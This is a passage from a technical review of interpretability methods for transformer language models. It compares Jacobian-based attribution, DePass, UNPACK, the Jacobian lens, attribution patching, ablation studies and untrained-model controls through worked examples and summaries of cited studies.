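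This is a good defence of the detached Jacobian as a record of one computation, but it works less well for causal claims. Replacing one token with another usually changes the input a lot, and it alters the attention weights and gates that the method holds fixed. Hidden states inside the model also vary continuously, so a later layer's response to small changes does matter.

In a steering experiment offered as further support, Golden takes a detached Jacobian from an intermediate layer for the phrase "The Golden Gate", applies it to the embeddings of a different phrase, and mixes the result into that phrase's hidden state at the same layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B also mentioned the bridge in unrelated sentences.

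The matrix clearly carries information about the bridge. But these are pilot results for one concept, and the method applies the matrix to inputs for which it does not describe the model exactly. A matrix with a stable rank near 1 also turns most inputs into multiples of nearly the same vector, so the method may work much like adding a fixed "Golden Gate" vector to the hidden state. Comparing the two would help show whether the rest of the matrix matters.

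The true Jacobian is better suited to questions about the effects of small changes. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how strongly each input token influences a prediction. They choose a direction in the final hidden state, such as the unembedding vector of a possible next word, and calculate how far a small change in each token's embedding could move the output in that direction. In one example with Llama 3.2 1B, the score of "truthful" was most sensitive to the earlier word "deceive". The influence measurements have no sign, so we can't tell whether "deceive" made "truthful" more or less likely. Liu and colleagues warn that their results are local and do not establish global causal circuits.

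### DePass and UNPACK

Other methods also divide up a model's output, but with different rules for the nonlinear operations. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits each hidden state into a sum of parts, such as one for each input token, and follows them through the layers. It holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, as Golden does. In the feed-forward network, it also fixes each neuron's activation and divides it among the parts with a softmax over how much each part adds to the neuron's input. The parts always add up to the model's actual hidden state.

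Suppose one part adds 2 to a neuron's input and another adds −1. The total is 1, so a SiLU neuron has an activation of 0.731. If we freeze the sigmoid, as Golden does for simple activation functions, the parts contribute 1.462 and −0.731. With DePass, they contribute 0.696 and 0.035. Both pairs add up to 0.731, but the second part's contribution is large and negative with the frozen sigmoid, and small and positive with DePass. DePass also gives a share to a part that adds nothing to the neuron's input, because the exponential of zero is 1.

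Hong and colleagues support DePass with a masking experiment as well as the exact sum. They gave models questions with misleading information and used DePass to find the tokens that contributed most to a direction associated with untruthful statements. On one factual benchmark, Llama-2-7b-chat answered 57.5% of questions correctly with no added information and 10.2% with misinformation. Masking these tokens raised accuracy to 43.1%, compared with 25.7% for an earlier method that masked the same number of tokens. Across six models and two benchmarks, DePass did better in 10 of 12 comparisons.

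This is useful evidence that DePass can rank input tokens, but much weaker evidence for how it divides credit inside a feed-forward network, because a different rule might produce nearly the same ranking.

In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) work backwards from the score of a chosen next token. Their method, UNPACK, treats both sub-blocks as key-value lookups, as Geva and colleagues did for the feed-forward network. It passes credit to the earlier components that made a key match or a neuron activate, and repeats this until all the credit reaches the input embeddings.

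UNPACK's default rule for attention is almost the reverse of Golden's. Golden credits the source of the content and takes the attention weights as given. UNPACK uses content to help decide which positions get credit, but at each position it credits the components that made the key match the query. Another version divides credit equally among keys, queries and values. Chen, van Stein and Plaat test six versions and describe the options as principled choices, which is fair, since the model's computation does not determine which one to use.

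They tested UNPACK on 100 prompts like the one about Alice and Bob. In GPT-2 small, the name that correctly completes the sentence received the most credit on 97% of prompts. The method also recovered three connections between attention heads that earlier patching experiments had found, including whether each connection ran through keys, queries or values. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the correct name received the most credit on every prompt. UNPACK is not exact, because it limits how much credit can grow when large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. But it follows routing, so on this task it recovers connections through keys and queries that an exact method with frozen attention weights would miss.

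### The Jacobian lens

A Jacobian for one text combines what a hidden state usually does with what it happens to do in that text. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which tries to isolate the usual effect by averaging. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

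where h_ℓ,t is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final hidden state at the same position or a later one. The average E runs over both positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data similar to pretraining data. For their main model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, they stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes added noise.

The lens multiplies a hidden state by J_ℓ and then applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding. This gives a ranked list of tokens that the hidden state tends to make the model output, immediately or later. When Sonnet 4.5 had to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens showed "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones.

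Averaging is meant to find concepts that the model could express in its output, whether or not it does so in a particular text. For example, a hidden state might represent "spider" while the model uses it only to work out a number of legs. The Jacobian for that text would emphasise the number. Averaging over many texts should partly cancel the effects specific to each and leave the general tendency to output "spider".

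The lens mixes the two questions from the start of this section. It averages true derivatives, which describe small changes, but then multiplies the average by the entire hidden state, as a method for dividing up the output would. The product is not a prediction of the output, and even for a single text it need not equal the output. We therefore have to judge the lens by how well its readings work in experiments.

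Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens with two simpler methods. The logit lens applies the unembedding to an intermediate hidden state, which is equivalent to replacing J_ℓ with the identity. The tuned lens uses a map trained at each layer to predict the model's output. On six sets of prompts that required a known intermediate concept, the Jacobian lens found the concept most reliably, but it was the worst of the three at predicting the next token. This is not necessarily a weakness, because the lens is meant to find concepts that the model has not yet expressed.

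They also tested whether the directions affect behaviour. They split the average hidden state for a concept into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variance. They then tried to change which item the model named when asked to think of, say, a sport. Swapping the lens parts of two concepts put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%, with both changes scaled to the same size. Some advantage is expected, because the lens selects directions for their effect on output tokens. But the result clearly shows that a small part of the hidden state can have most of the effect in a large model.

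### What averaging can remove

Suppose the output is ab, where a is the entry we change and b depends on the context. b is 1 in half of all texts and −1 in the other half. The derivative with respect to a is b, so its average is zero. We would conclude from the averaged Jacobian that a has no effect, although in every text changing a moves the output by the same amount, up or down.

If the slope b is 1 in three quarters of texts and −1 in the rest, its average is 0.5. No text has that slope, and the average has the wrong sign for a quarter of them. A slope of 0.5 in every text would also give the same average.

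We can distinguish these cases by also measuring the average size of the individual Jacobians. For the Frobenius norm,

E‖J‖² = ‖E[J]‖² + E‖J − E[J]‖²

The first term on the right is the response that texts share, and the second is the variation that averaging removes. In the half-and-half case, the left side is 1 and the shared part is 0. With three quarters, the shared part is 0.25, so averaging removes 75% of the squared response. A researcher who reports only the averaged Jacobian leaves out how much of the squared response it represents.

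Averaging affects the four-term split as well. The average of a layer's Jacobian is

E[J] = I + E[A] + E[F] + E[FA]

and E[FA] need not equal E[F]E[A]. Suppose A and F are both 0.5 in half of texts and both −0.5 in the rest. Their averages are zero, but FA is 0.25 in every text. The averaged split would show no attention term, no feed-forward term and a steady interaction term. If we averaged the two sub-blocks separately and then multiplied (I + E[F]) by (I + E[A]), we would get 1, while the correct average is 1.25.

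In one variant of the Jacobian lens, Gurnee and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed by blocking derivatives through queries and keys, which leaves only attention's value path. The feed-forward network and normalisation still respond normally, unlike in Golden's method. This variant performed about as well as the standard lens, and its directions sometimes had larger causal effects. Routing may still have large effects in individual texts. It depends heavily on context, and the same change can draw attention towards a token in one text and away from it in another, so these effects may mostly cancel in the average.

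A few extreme texts could also dominate the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that the individual Jacobians sometimes had heavy-tailed distributions, with rare values far from the rest, so they tried replacing the mean with the median and excluding outliers. The results were fairly consistent. The lens also beat both alternatives with as few as 10 texts. Both findings make it less likely that the readings depend on a few unusual texts. They do not show how much of the response averaging has removed, because a shared component can be stable and still be a small part of the total.

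### What reviewers and a replication support

Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, which invited outside researchers to respond to their paper. The responses appear in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache call averaging the "conceptual heart" of the method. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, calls it crude.

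Nanda is nevertheless convinced by two of the paper's main claims, that language models keep some intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens is better than the logit lens at finding it. He is somewhat persuaded that the lens is useful in practice, mainly for suggesting hypotheses about odd behaviour, but he expects it to miss some concepts and produce many false positives. He takes no strong position on whether this working memory resembles the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists use to explain conscious access.

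Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia tried to replicate the results on Qwen 3.6 27B, with a lens averaged over 25 texts. The results were mixed:

| Experiment | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
| Instructing the model to think of a concept | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping concepts across languages | Replicated |
| Finding the intended word behind a typo | Replicated |
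| Combining two facts | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
| Planning rhymes and doing arithmetic | Did not replicate |

Nanda suggests that the failures may come from mistakes in the replication or from a weaker model. The failures on combined facts may occur because pairs such as France and Paris have closely related vectors, so swapping one partly swaps the other. The replication is evidence that the lens works on models other than Anthropic's, but it does not support every finding in the original paper.

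The lens gives only indirect evidence about the roles of attention and feed-forward networks, because J_ℓ combines every sub-block after layer ℓ. Nanda notes that when Gurnee and colleagues restricted the lens to effects at the same position, it was only slightly better than the logit lens at finding concepts. Most of the full lens's measured advantage came from including effects on later positions. A hidden state can affect later positions only through attention, so that advantage must depend on paths with at least one attention step. Those paths can also pass through many feed-forward networks, and the comparison does not show what the networks add.

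Nanda argues that the lens helps to identify the variables a model stores but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. His team found a possible exception in Qwen. On ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens that mean "what does it mean", as if the model were representing a step it was about to take. Pushing hidden states away from the directions for these tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and wordplay, although removing the directions had little effect. Nanda describes this finding as preliminary.

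Gurnee and colleagues do not know how to interpret the first third of the layers, where readings are mostly noise. Those layers may hold nothing the model could put into words, or they may hold such content in a form the lens can't read, because an average over all the layers in between is a poor guide to what early layers do. A change in the readings partway through a model could therefore come from the model or the method. The same ambiguity applies when they compare a base model with its post-trained version, since a single averaged matrix might suit one model better than the other.

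### Matching the method to the question

Each method is useful for a different question, and the parts that it holds fixed largely determine which one.

| Method | What it holds fixed | Question it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| True Jacobian, as in Jacobian Scopes | Nothing | How would this output respond to a small change in the input? |
| True Jacobian with fixed attention patterns | Attention weights | How would the output respond if attention could not shift between tokens? |
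| Golden's detached Jacobian | Attention weights, gates and normalisation factors | Which tokens supplied the content of this output, given where attention went and which gates were open? |
| DePass | Attention weights, normalisation factors and neuron activations | How much of this output belongs to each chosen part, if a softmax divides each neuron's activation? |
| UNPACK | All values from one run, and in the default version the query | Which earlier components led the model to select what it used for this prediction? |
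| Jacobian lens | Nothing within a text, but it averages over positions and texts | What does a hidden state like this usually make the model more likely to say? |
| Jacobian lens with fixed attention patterns | Attention weights within each text, before averaging | How much of that usual effect remains without shifts in attention? |

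## Whether Jacobians predict the effect of removing a component

Removing a component takes away its whole output, which changes the input to later components. To predict the effect from derivatives, we need the component's output and the Jacobians of everything after it, but not the component's own Jacobian. The prediction can still be far off, because derivatives approximate the effect of small changes and removing a component is a large one.

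### The terms a Jacobian leaves out

Let a be a component's output on some text, and let M be a score for the model's final output, such as the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. An intervention changes a by δ. In zero ablation δ is −a, and in activation patching it is the output on another text minus a. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, expand the effect as a Taylor series:

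M(a + δ) − M(a) = g·δ + ½δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here g is the gradient of M with respect to a, H is the matrix of second derivatives, and Φ is the sum of all higher-order terms. In the one-number layer from earlier sections, attention adds −1, so removing it means δ = +1. The layer's output then rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

| Term | What it needs | Does a Jacobian split contain it? | One-number layer |
|---|---|---|---|
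| g·δ | The component's output and all later Jacobians | Only the later Jacobians | 0.6 |
| ½δᵀHδ | How the later Jacobians change as the component disappears | No | −0.2 |
| Φ(δ) | How that curvature itself changes along the way | No | 0 |

The first-order term is 0.6 because the state between the sub-blocks rises by 1 and the rest of the layer has a slope of 1 − 0.4. The calculation does not use attention's own Jacobian, 0.5.

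The same holds for whole layers. Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, derive the first-order effect of bypassing layer l, which adds f to the residual stream. With the minus sign that a removal requires (their formula omits it), the loss changes by about

−∇L·(I + J_N)…(I + J_{l+1}) f

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the final hidden state, N is the last layer, and each J is the Jacobian of a later layer's update. J_l is absent. If we remove only attention from a layer, that layer's feed-forward network comes next, so (I + F) multiplies attention's output, and A and FA drop out. A large A is therefore no evidence, even to first order, that removing attention would do damage.

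### How far first-order estimates miss

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching each component as g·δ, using a single gradient calculation for all components. Zhang and Wang compared these estimates with measured effects in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest measured effects, the average error varied from 7% to 69% of the range of effects. They then added the second-order term, either once or in five smaller steps from a to a + δ.

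| Model and task | First order | With curvature | Curvature in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, comparing numbers | 7.4% | 0.6% | not run |
| GPT-2, naming the recipient | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, naming the recipient | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Pythia-410M, naming the recipient | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, recalling facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

In the first three rows, curvature accounts for most of the error. In the fourth, δ is so large that a single correction overshoots. With enough steps the corrected estimate must converge to the measured effect, so the remaining 64% in the last row means either that the score bends very sharply along the path or that the two measurements differ for some other reason.

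The curvature of the final score comes mostly from the rest of the network, not the component itself. Zhang and Wang found that it was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the component's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the first-order estimates with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%. A researcher therefore can't tell from a component's nonlinearity whether its first-order estimate is reliable.

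Averaging over more prompts may not help either. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) shows that a component's errors tend to recur with the same sign across prompts. In the paper's GPT-2 example, four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Because the errors recur, they can also be corrected. On factual questions, corrections learned from a few measured prompts cut the error in components' average effects by 75% to 79%.

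First-order estimates can also fail almost completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compares estimated and measured effects in π0.5, a model that turns images and instructions into robot actions, and reports a correlation of 0.089, which is not statistically significant. One type of altered input had the largest positive estimated effect, but its effect measured by patching was negative.

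### Gradients, fine-tuning changes and removals

Abbes and colleagues argue that three common measures of a layer's importance are different functionals of the loss, or rules for turning the loss function into a number. The first is the size of the gradient with respect to the layer's weights, which they compare to a tangent because it describes the loss at one point. The second is how far fine-tuning moves the weights, which they compare to a chord between two points. The third is the rise in loss when the layer is absent, which they call a jump.

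Two layers can have the same loss gradient but differ in how far fine-tuning moves their weights and how much removing them raises the loss. Suppose each layer has one weight, equal to 2, and the loss has a slope of −1 in each weight. The loss is quadratic, with a curvature of 4 for one weight and 0.5 for the other. Fine-tuning moves each weight to its minimum, a distance of 1 divided by the curvature. Removing a layer sets its weight to zero, which raises the loss by 2 plus twice the curvature.

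| Layer | Gradient size | Fine-tuning change | Loss increase on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 10 |
| Curvature 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The gradient does not separate the layers, and the other two measures rank them in opposite orders. Abbes and colleagues write that the three measures could agree only if the loss were quadratic with equal curvature in every direction, or if the removal were infinitesimal. Equal curvature would make the gradient and the fine-tuning change agree, but the effect of removal would still depend on the size of the weights.

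Their measurements fit the argument. In every Qwen3 and Llama model they tested with up to 14 billion parameters, removal did the most damage in early layers, while fine-tuning changed late layers most. At 32 and 70 billion parameters, the ranking of layers by removal damage was nearly unrelated to the ranking by fine-tuning change. Across the transformers, the gradient ranking had an average correlation of 0.47 with the removal ranking and −0.66 with the fine-tuning ranking. The gradient is therefore a weak guide to the effect of removal. The gradient profiles were also nearly flat across layers, so small differences decided much of the gradient ranking.

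The comparison shows that taking a derivative and removing a component can lead to different conclusions, even about which layers matter. The gradients are with respect to weights, and the comparison covers whole layers, so it doesn't test a split between attention and feed-forward networks.

### Removing one sub-block from a chosen layer onward

Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, removed attention and the feed-forward network one at a time in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers and runs the two sub-blocks in parallel. For every starting layer, they set one sub-block's output to zero in that layer and all later ones. They show results for two prompts, "It would be a good idea to use this technique when" and "While neural networks excel at pattern recognition, symbolic methods".

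They conclude that attention mainly reorganises context in early layers and that feed-forward networks mainly refine the prediction in late ones. To test the first half, they removed attention at every position except the last and tracked the predictions that follow "recognition" and "symbolic". They measured the entropy of each prediction, which is higher when the model is less certain, and the gap between the top two logits. After "recognition", the entropy changed by 7.77 when the removal started at layer 1 and by only 0.20 when it started at layer 23. But a later start also removes fewer layers, so we would expect some decline whatever attention does. The decline was also uneven, since after "symbolic" the entropy changed by 0.44 for a start at layer 2 and by 2.39 for a start at layer 10.

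For the final position, they removed each sub-block at all positions and recorded where the model's original top prediction ended up in the new ranking. The first prompt gave these results:

| First layer affected | Rank without attention | Rank without feed-forward | Entropy change without attention | Entropy change without feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 346 | 29,138 | 4.17 | 2.41 |
| 4 | 8 | 112 | 0.09 | 1.44 |
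| 10 | 9 | 2 | 0.39 | 3.70 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 | 0.56 | 5.03 |
| 16 | 2 | 1 | 0.39 | 4.53 |
| 23 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |

The ranks go against the conclusion of "attention early, feed-forward late". Removing feed-forward networks from the start does far more harm than removing attention, but by layer 10 removing attention does more harm. The entropy supports the conclusion better, since from layer 4 onward, removing feed-forward networks changes it much more than removing attention does. The evidence comes from one model and two published prompts, and the measures partly conflict. Nishikawa and colleagues say that other prompts gave similar results, but they do not show them.

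The study involves no Jacobians, so it can't test their predictions directly. But the disagreement between rank and entropy shows that the effect of removing a component depends on which score M we choose. This matters for prediction because the norms of A and F don't involve a score.

### Different kinds of failure

A norm also reduces a component's response to one number, whereas removing different components can have different kinds of effects. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) borrowed a test from the study of aphasia, the loss of language abilities through brain damage. They set 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the entries to zero in one weight matrix in one layer at a time. The seven matrices they tested were attention's query, key, value and output matrices and the feed-forward network's gate, up and down matrices. The models were five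 versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, each with about a billion parameters. Another language model then checked the damaged models' answers to 20 prompts for 21 symptoms, which produced 112,426 records.

The share of answers with at least one symptom was similar after feed-forward damage (59.4%) and attention damage (56.8%), but the mix of symptoms differed more clearly. Feed-forward damage led more often to unclear meaning (by 2.2 percentage points), stock phrases (1.7 points) and answers that left the topic (1.6 points). Attention damage shifted the mix towards broken fluency and errors that resemble mispronunciations. The distance between the two symptom profiles, which combines the differences over all symptoms, was 3.7 points and rose to 8.1 points when the whole matrix was set to zero.

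The contrast persisted with a different scoring model, although details for individual symptoms changed. It is reliable evidence of a small difference, but the lesions do not all disable attention and the feed-forward network to the same extent. At 100% damage, several of the seven interventions are identical in these models. Zeroing the gate, up or down matrix makes the feed-forward output zero, and zeroing the value or output matrix does the same to attention. Zeroing the query or key matrix makes all attention scores equal, so attention still passes on content, averaged over the positions it can see. Half of the attention lesions therefore remove only routing, while all the feed-forward lesions remove the sub-block's output. This could make attention look less essential than it is.

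Damage to early layers did the most harm, while damage more than about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect on the symptoms.

### Patching and ablating the same circuit

Khemais compared patching with ablation on one set of components in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The task was indirect object identification, in which the model must name the person who receives an item. Each of the five instances was a pair of prompts with two people's roles swapped. Khemais searched all 336 attention heads and 28 feed-forward networks for the six components whose patching best turned the model's answer on one prompt into its answer on the other, then set those six outputs to zero on both prompts and measured how much of the original difference in scores remained.

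| Names | Difference restored by patching | Difference left after ablation | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 100% | 25% | 0.124 |
| Alice and Bob | 96% | 22% | 0.327 |
| Sarah and Tom | 100% | 17% | 0.066 |
| Anna and Mike | 100% | 76% | not applicable |
| Lucy and Sam | 67% | 40% | not applicable |

One head, in layer 25, appeared in all five circuits, and another appeared in four. For Anna and Mike, patching six components was enough to change the answer completely, but removing them left three quarters of the difference. Other components can apparently carry the same information.

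To measure the interaction, Khemais removed one head and one feed-forward network together, compared the joint effect with the sum of their separate effects, and divided the difference by the combined size of the separate effects. Khemais could do this in only three instances, because the other two circuits contained no feed-forward network. The difference was 7% to 33% of the combined size. First-order Jacobian estimates are additive, so their sum would miss the joint effect by that much even if they matched each single removal exactly.

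In all three pairs, the head and the feed-forward network were in different layers, and in two of them the feed-forward network came first. The experiment therefore tests only interaction across layers, for which there is no useful bound, and not the formula for interaction within a layer. Three pairs on one task are also too few to show how large cross-layer interactions usually are.

### Unusual states and self-repair

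Ablation is an imperfect standard for judging Jacobians. Nishikawa and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing in their experiments may create unusual states, so some of the damage may come from those states rather than from the missing component. Other replacements have so far led to similar conclusions. Roll and colleagues found similar symptom profiles when they replaced weights with their mean instead of zero, and Li and Subramani reached the same conclusions about their circuits with mean ablation.

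First-order estimates are also inaccurate when the replacement is more natural than zeros. In Zhang and Wang's tests with swapped names, each component received an output that the model really produces on a normal sentence, and the errors still ranged from 15% to 22%. The errors therefore don't come only from using zeros, although even these replacements aren't fully natural, because patching one component creates a combination of activations that no single text would produce.

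Self-repair is a more serious complication, because the measured damage is the component's normal effect minus the repair. Larger models may show no visible damage. Roll and colleagues found no detectable symptoms when they ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model. When they removed only 25% of the weights in several layers together, gate damage produced repetitive loops in 41% of answers and key damage in 2%.

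A Jacobian captures part of this repair. In the one-number layer, the feed-forward network offsets the loss of attention by 0.6, and the gradient includes 0.4 of that. Components that always counteract a signal, like most of those Ahmad and colleagues found, are therefore mostly visible in the gradient. A backup head that becomes active only after another head is removed can have almost no gradient in the intact model, so a first-order estimate would miss it.

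The damage that remains after the rest of the model compensates for a component's removal shows whether the model can do without that component. But this compensation hides what the component does in normal operation, so a derivative taken at the intact model may be more informative about its normal role.

### What agreement between methods would add

The choice of attribution method can affect even the balance between attention and feed-forward networks in a circuit. In Li and Subramani's circuits for Llama-3.2-3B, feed-forward networks made up as much as 41% of a circuit, although they are about 4% of the components. For the Gemma 2 models, one of the two attribution methods produced circuits that were 94% to 98% feed-forward networks. Part of the imbalance may come from the choice of units, since each feed-forward network is scored whole while attention is split into heads. But the two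 methods scored the same units and still produced circuits with different proportions of attention and feed-forward components.

Agreement between methods is most useful when they fail for different reasons. A gradient estimate leaves out curvature, zero ablation creates unusual states, and patching depends on the researcher's choice of second text. If all three rank the same sub-block highest, using the same score and comparable units, the ranking is much less likely to be an artefact of one method. Agreement between two methods that both rely on first derivatives adds less, because both omit the same higher-order terms and can be wrong in the same way.

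Removing a component gradually would show where the Jacobian stops being reliable. If we remove a fraction t of attention's output in the one-number layer, the layer's output changes by 0.6t − 0.2t², while the Jacobian predicts 0.6t. At t = 0.1 the change is 0.058, close to the predicted 0.06, but at t = 1 it is 0.4 and the prediction is 0.6. Agreement all the way to t = 1 would be evidence that the Jacobian predicts the effect of full removal, whereas agreement at small t mainly confirms that the derivative is correct.

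To identify unreliable estimates with less computation, Zhang and Wang divide the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term. The ratio is one third in this example. In Pythia-410M, 40% of components were flagged at a threshold of 0.3, including 89% of those whose estimates were off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large, so the ratio is better for choosing which removals to measure than as a substitute for measuring them.

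## Which roles come from the architecture and which from pretraining

Only attention carries information between token positions, whatever the weights, so finding this in a trained model's Jacobians is not evidence of an effect of training. To attribute a role to pretraining, we need to compare the trained model with an untrained one. Such comparisons have found learned structure in the Jacobians of whole layers and of feed-forward networks. Other experiments suggest that training tends to produce the usual division of labour, with simple associations in the feed-forward networks, but that the architecture does not require it.

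### What holds for any weights

In a decoder-only model, a token can't affect earlier positions, so almost half of the blocks in attention's Jacobian are zero before training. The architecture also limits each head's output. *A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (Ndubuaku, Mosoyan and colleagues, 2026) points out that before the output matrix is applied, this output is a weighted average of value vectors, so it can't be longer than the longest of them.

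The architecture can also produce patterns that look learned. Language models tend to use information at the start and end of a long text better than information in the middle, and Chowdhury shows that the Jacobian has a similar U-shape before any training. Because random weights spread attention almost evenly, the last token of a three-token text takes a third of its attention output from each token. After two such layers, the shares are 61% from the first token, 28% from the second and 11% from the third, because the first token also contributes through the second.

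The residual stream raises the share of the last token. If each layer keeps half of a token's own vector and takes the other half from attention, the shares after two layers are 32%, 24% and 44%. The middle token now has the least influence, even though the calculation ignores what the tokens are.

Chowdhury compared a 24-layer Qwen2 model before and after pretraining, using 200 texts of 2,048 tokens. Both versions had the U-shape, but the pretrained one also had sharp peaks. To find out what caused them, Chowdhury joined 300-token excerpts from unrelated documents. The pretrained model's peaks fell at the joins, while the untrained model's curve stayed smooth. The peaks are therefore learned, and the architecture alone is enough to produce the U-shape. Training could still help maintain the U-shape in the pretrained model.

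### Choosing an untrained control

Researchers commonly get random weights for an untrained control in one of two ways. They use the checkpoint from step 0, which contains the weights training started from, or they replace each trained matrix with random numbers that have the same mean and variance, which preserves the size of the weights but destroys their pattern.

The size of the weights matters for Jacobians because the residual stream makes a layer's Jacobian I + R, where R is the sum of the attention, feed-forward and interaction terms. If no singular value of R exceeds 0.1, every singular value of the layer's Jacobian lies between 0.9 and 1.1, so the layer preserves all directions almost equally. If training only made R larger, the layer could shrink some directions and stretch others without any learned pattern in the weights. A difference from step 0 could therefore come from larger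 weights alone. Comparing with random weights of matched size rules out this explanation, but the model never passes through that state in training, so it is safer to use both controls.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) showed why a control is necessary. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They then had a language model describe what each feature responded to, and scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active.

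In many settings, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. Without this control, a high score would have looked like evidence of learned concepts. But features in trained models became less tied to individual tokens in later layers, while those in random models mostly responded to one token or a few. On several measures, the size-matched random models were also closer to the trained model than the step-0 model was. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because weight sizes change during training.

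### Whole-layer Jacobians before and after training

In *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) give the most detailed comparison of trained and untrained Jacobians. They studied Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, using the last token of each of 1,000 samples from Wikipedia articles in the WikiText dataset. For OLMo they used three checkpoints: step 0, step 471,000 and the final pretraining step, about 1.41 million. The Gemma model was instruction-tuned, so its results can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

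One of their main measures is non-normality. The eigenvalues of a matrix are the factors by which it scales the directions that it does not turn. In a normal matrix, the sizes of the eigenvalues equal the singular values, so they give a complete account of how much the matrix stretches things. In a non-normal matrix, they do not. For example:

```
J = | 0.5   4  |
    |  0   0.5 |
```

A layer with this Jacobian would greatly amplify some changes, even though both eigenvalues are 0.5 and repeating the layer many times would eventually shrink every change. For example, a change of (0, 1) becomes (4, 0.5), which is about four times as long.

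Fernando and Guitchounts measure non-normality by the share of a matrix's squared Frobenius norm that its eigenvalues don't account for. The square root of that share is 0 for a normal matrix and about 0.98 in the example. They also measure self-alignment, the overlap between the 64 input directions to which a layer responds most strongly and the 64 output directions of those responses. Self-alignment is 1 for a symmetric matrix and about 0.016 for unrelated directions.

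In Llama, non-normality fell from 0.91 in an early layer to 0.47 in a late one, while self-alignment rose from 0.04 to 0.70. Most of this rise in symmetry came from the residual stream, which adds the identity to each layer's Jacobian. With the identity subtracted, self-alignment stayed below about 0.20 in every layer. The late layer looked more symmetric because the rest of its Jacobian was smaller relative to the identity.

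Their other main measure is effective rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix preserves. It uses each squared singular value's share of the total, pᵢ:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ)

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. Singular values of 3 and 1 have shares of 0.9 and 0.1 and give about 1.4, because most of the response is in one direction.

Multiplying the Jacobians of all layers gives the response of the final hidden state to a change at the start. The effective rank of this product was 6.7 in Llama and 5.9 in Gemma, although their hidden states have 4,096 and 2,560 entries. OLMo's checkpoints show how far training is responsible:

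| Measurement in OLMo 3 7B | Step 0 | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Effective rank across all 32 layers | 326 | 42 |
| Self-alignment, layers 0–4 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Self-alignment, layers 5–19 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Self-alignment, layers 20–31 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Overlap between one layer's output directions and the next layer's input directions, relative to chance | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Layers in which entries that bridge groups have larger effects | 0 | 24 |

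The fall in effective rank is the clearest sign of learning. Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as two orders of magnitude, but the rank fell from 326 in the untrained model to 42 in the trained one, a factor of about eight. Another calculation in the paper gives 55.5 for the trained model, which would make the factor about six. The true fall may be larger, because they kept only 512 directions when multiplying the OLMo Jacobians. This limit could lower the untrained figure a lot, but it should matter less for a trained model that concentrates its response in a few directions.

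The change in symmetry across layers comes from both architecture and training. At step 0, late layers were already nearly symmetric and early layers less so. Training then reduced self-alignment at all depths, most of all in the middle layers. Fernando and Guitchounts credit both sources in their detailed results, although their abstract calls the change learned.

The last row of the table concerns groups of entries in the hidden state that tend to vary together. At step 0, these groups accounted for more of the Jacobian than random groups of the same size in all 32 layers, so this pattern does not require training. A link between an entry's position among the groups and the effect of changing it emerged during training. At step 471,000, changing an entry that bridged several groups had a larger than usual effect in 14 layers, and by the final step this was true in 24. The trained Gemma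 model had the opposite pattern in 13 of its 42 layers, so the direction of this link differs between models.

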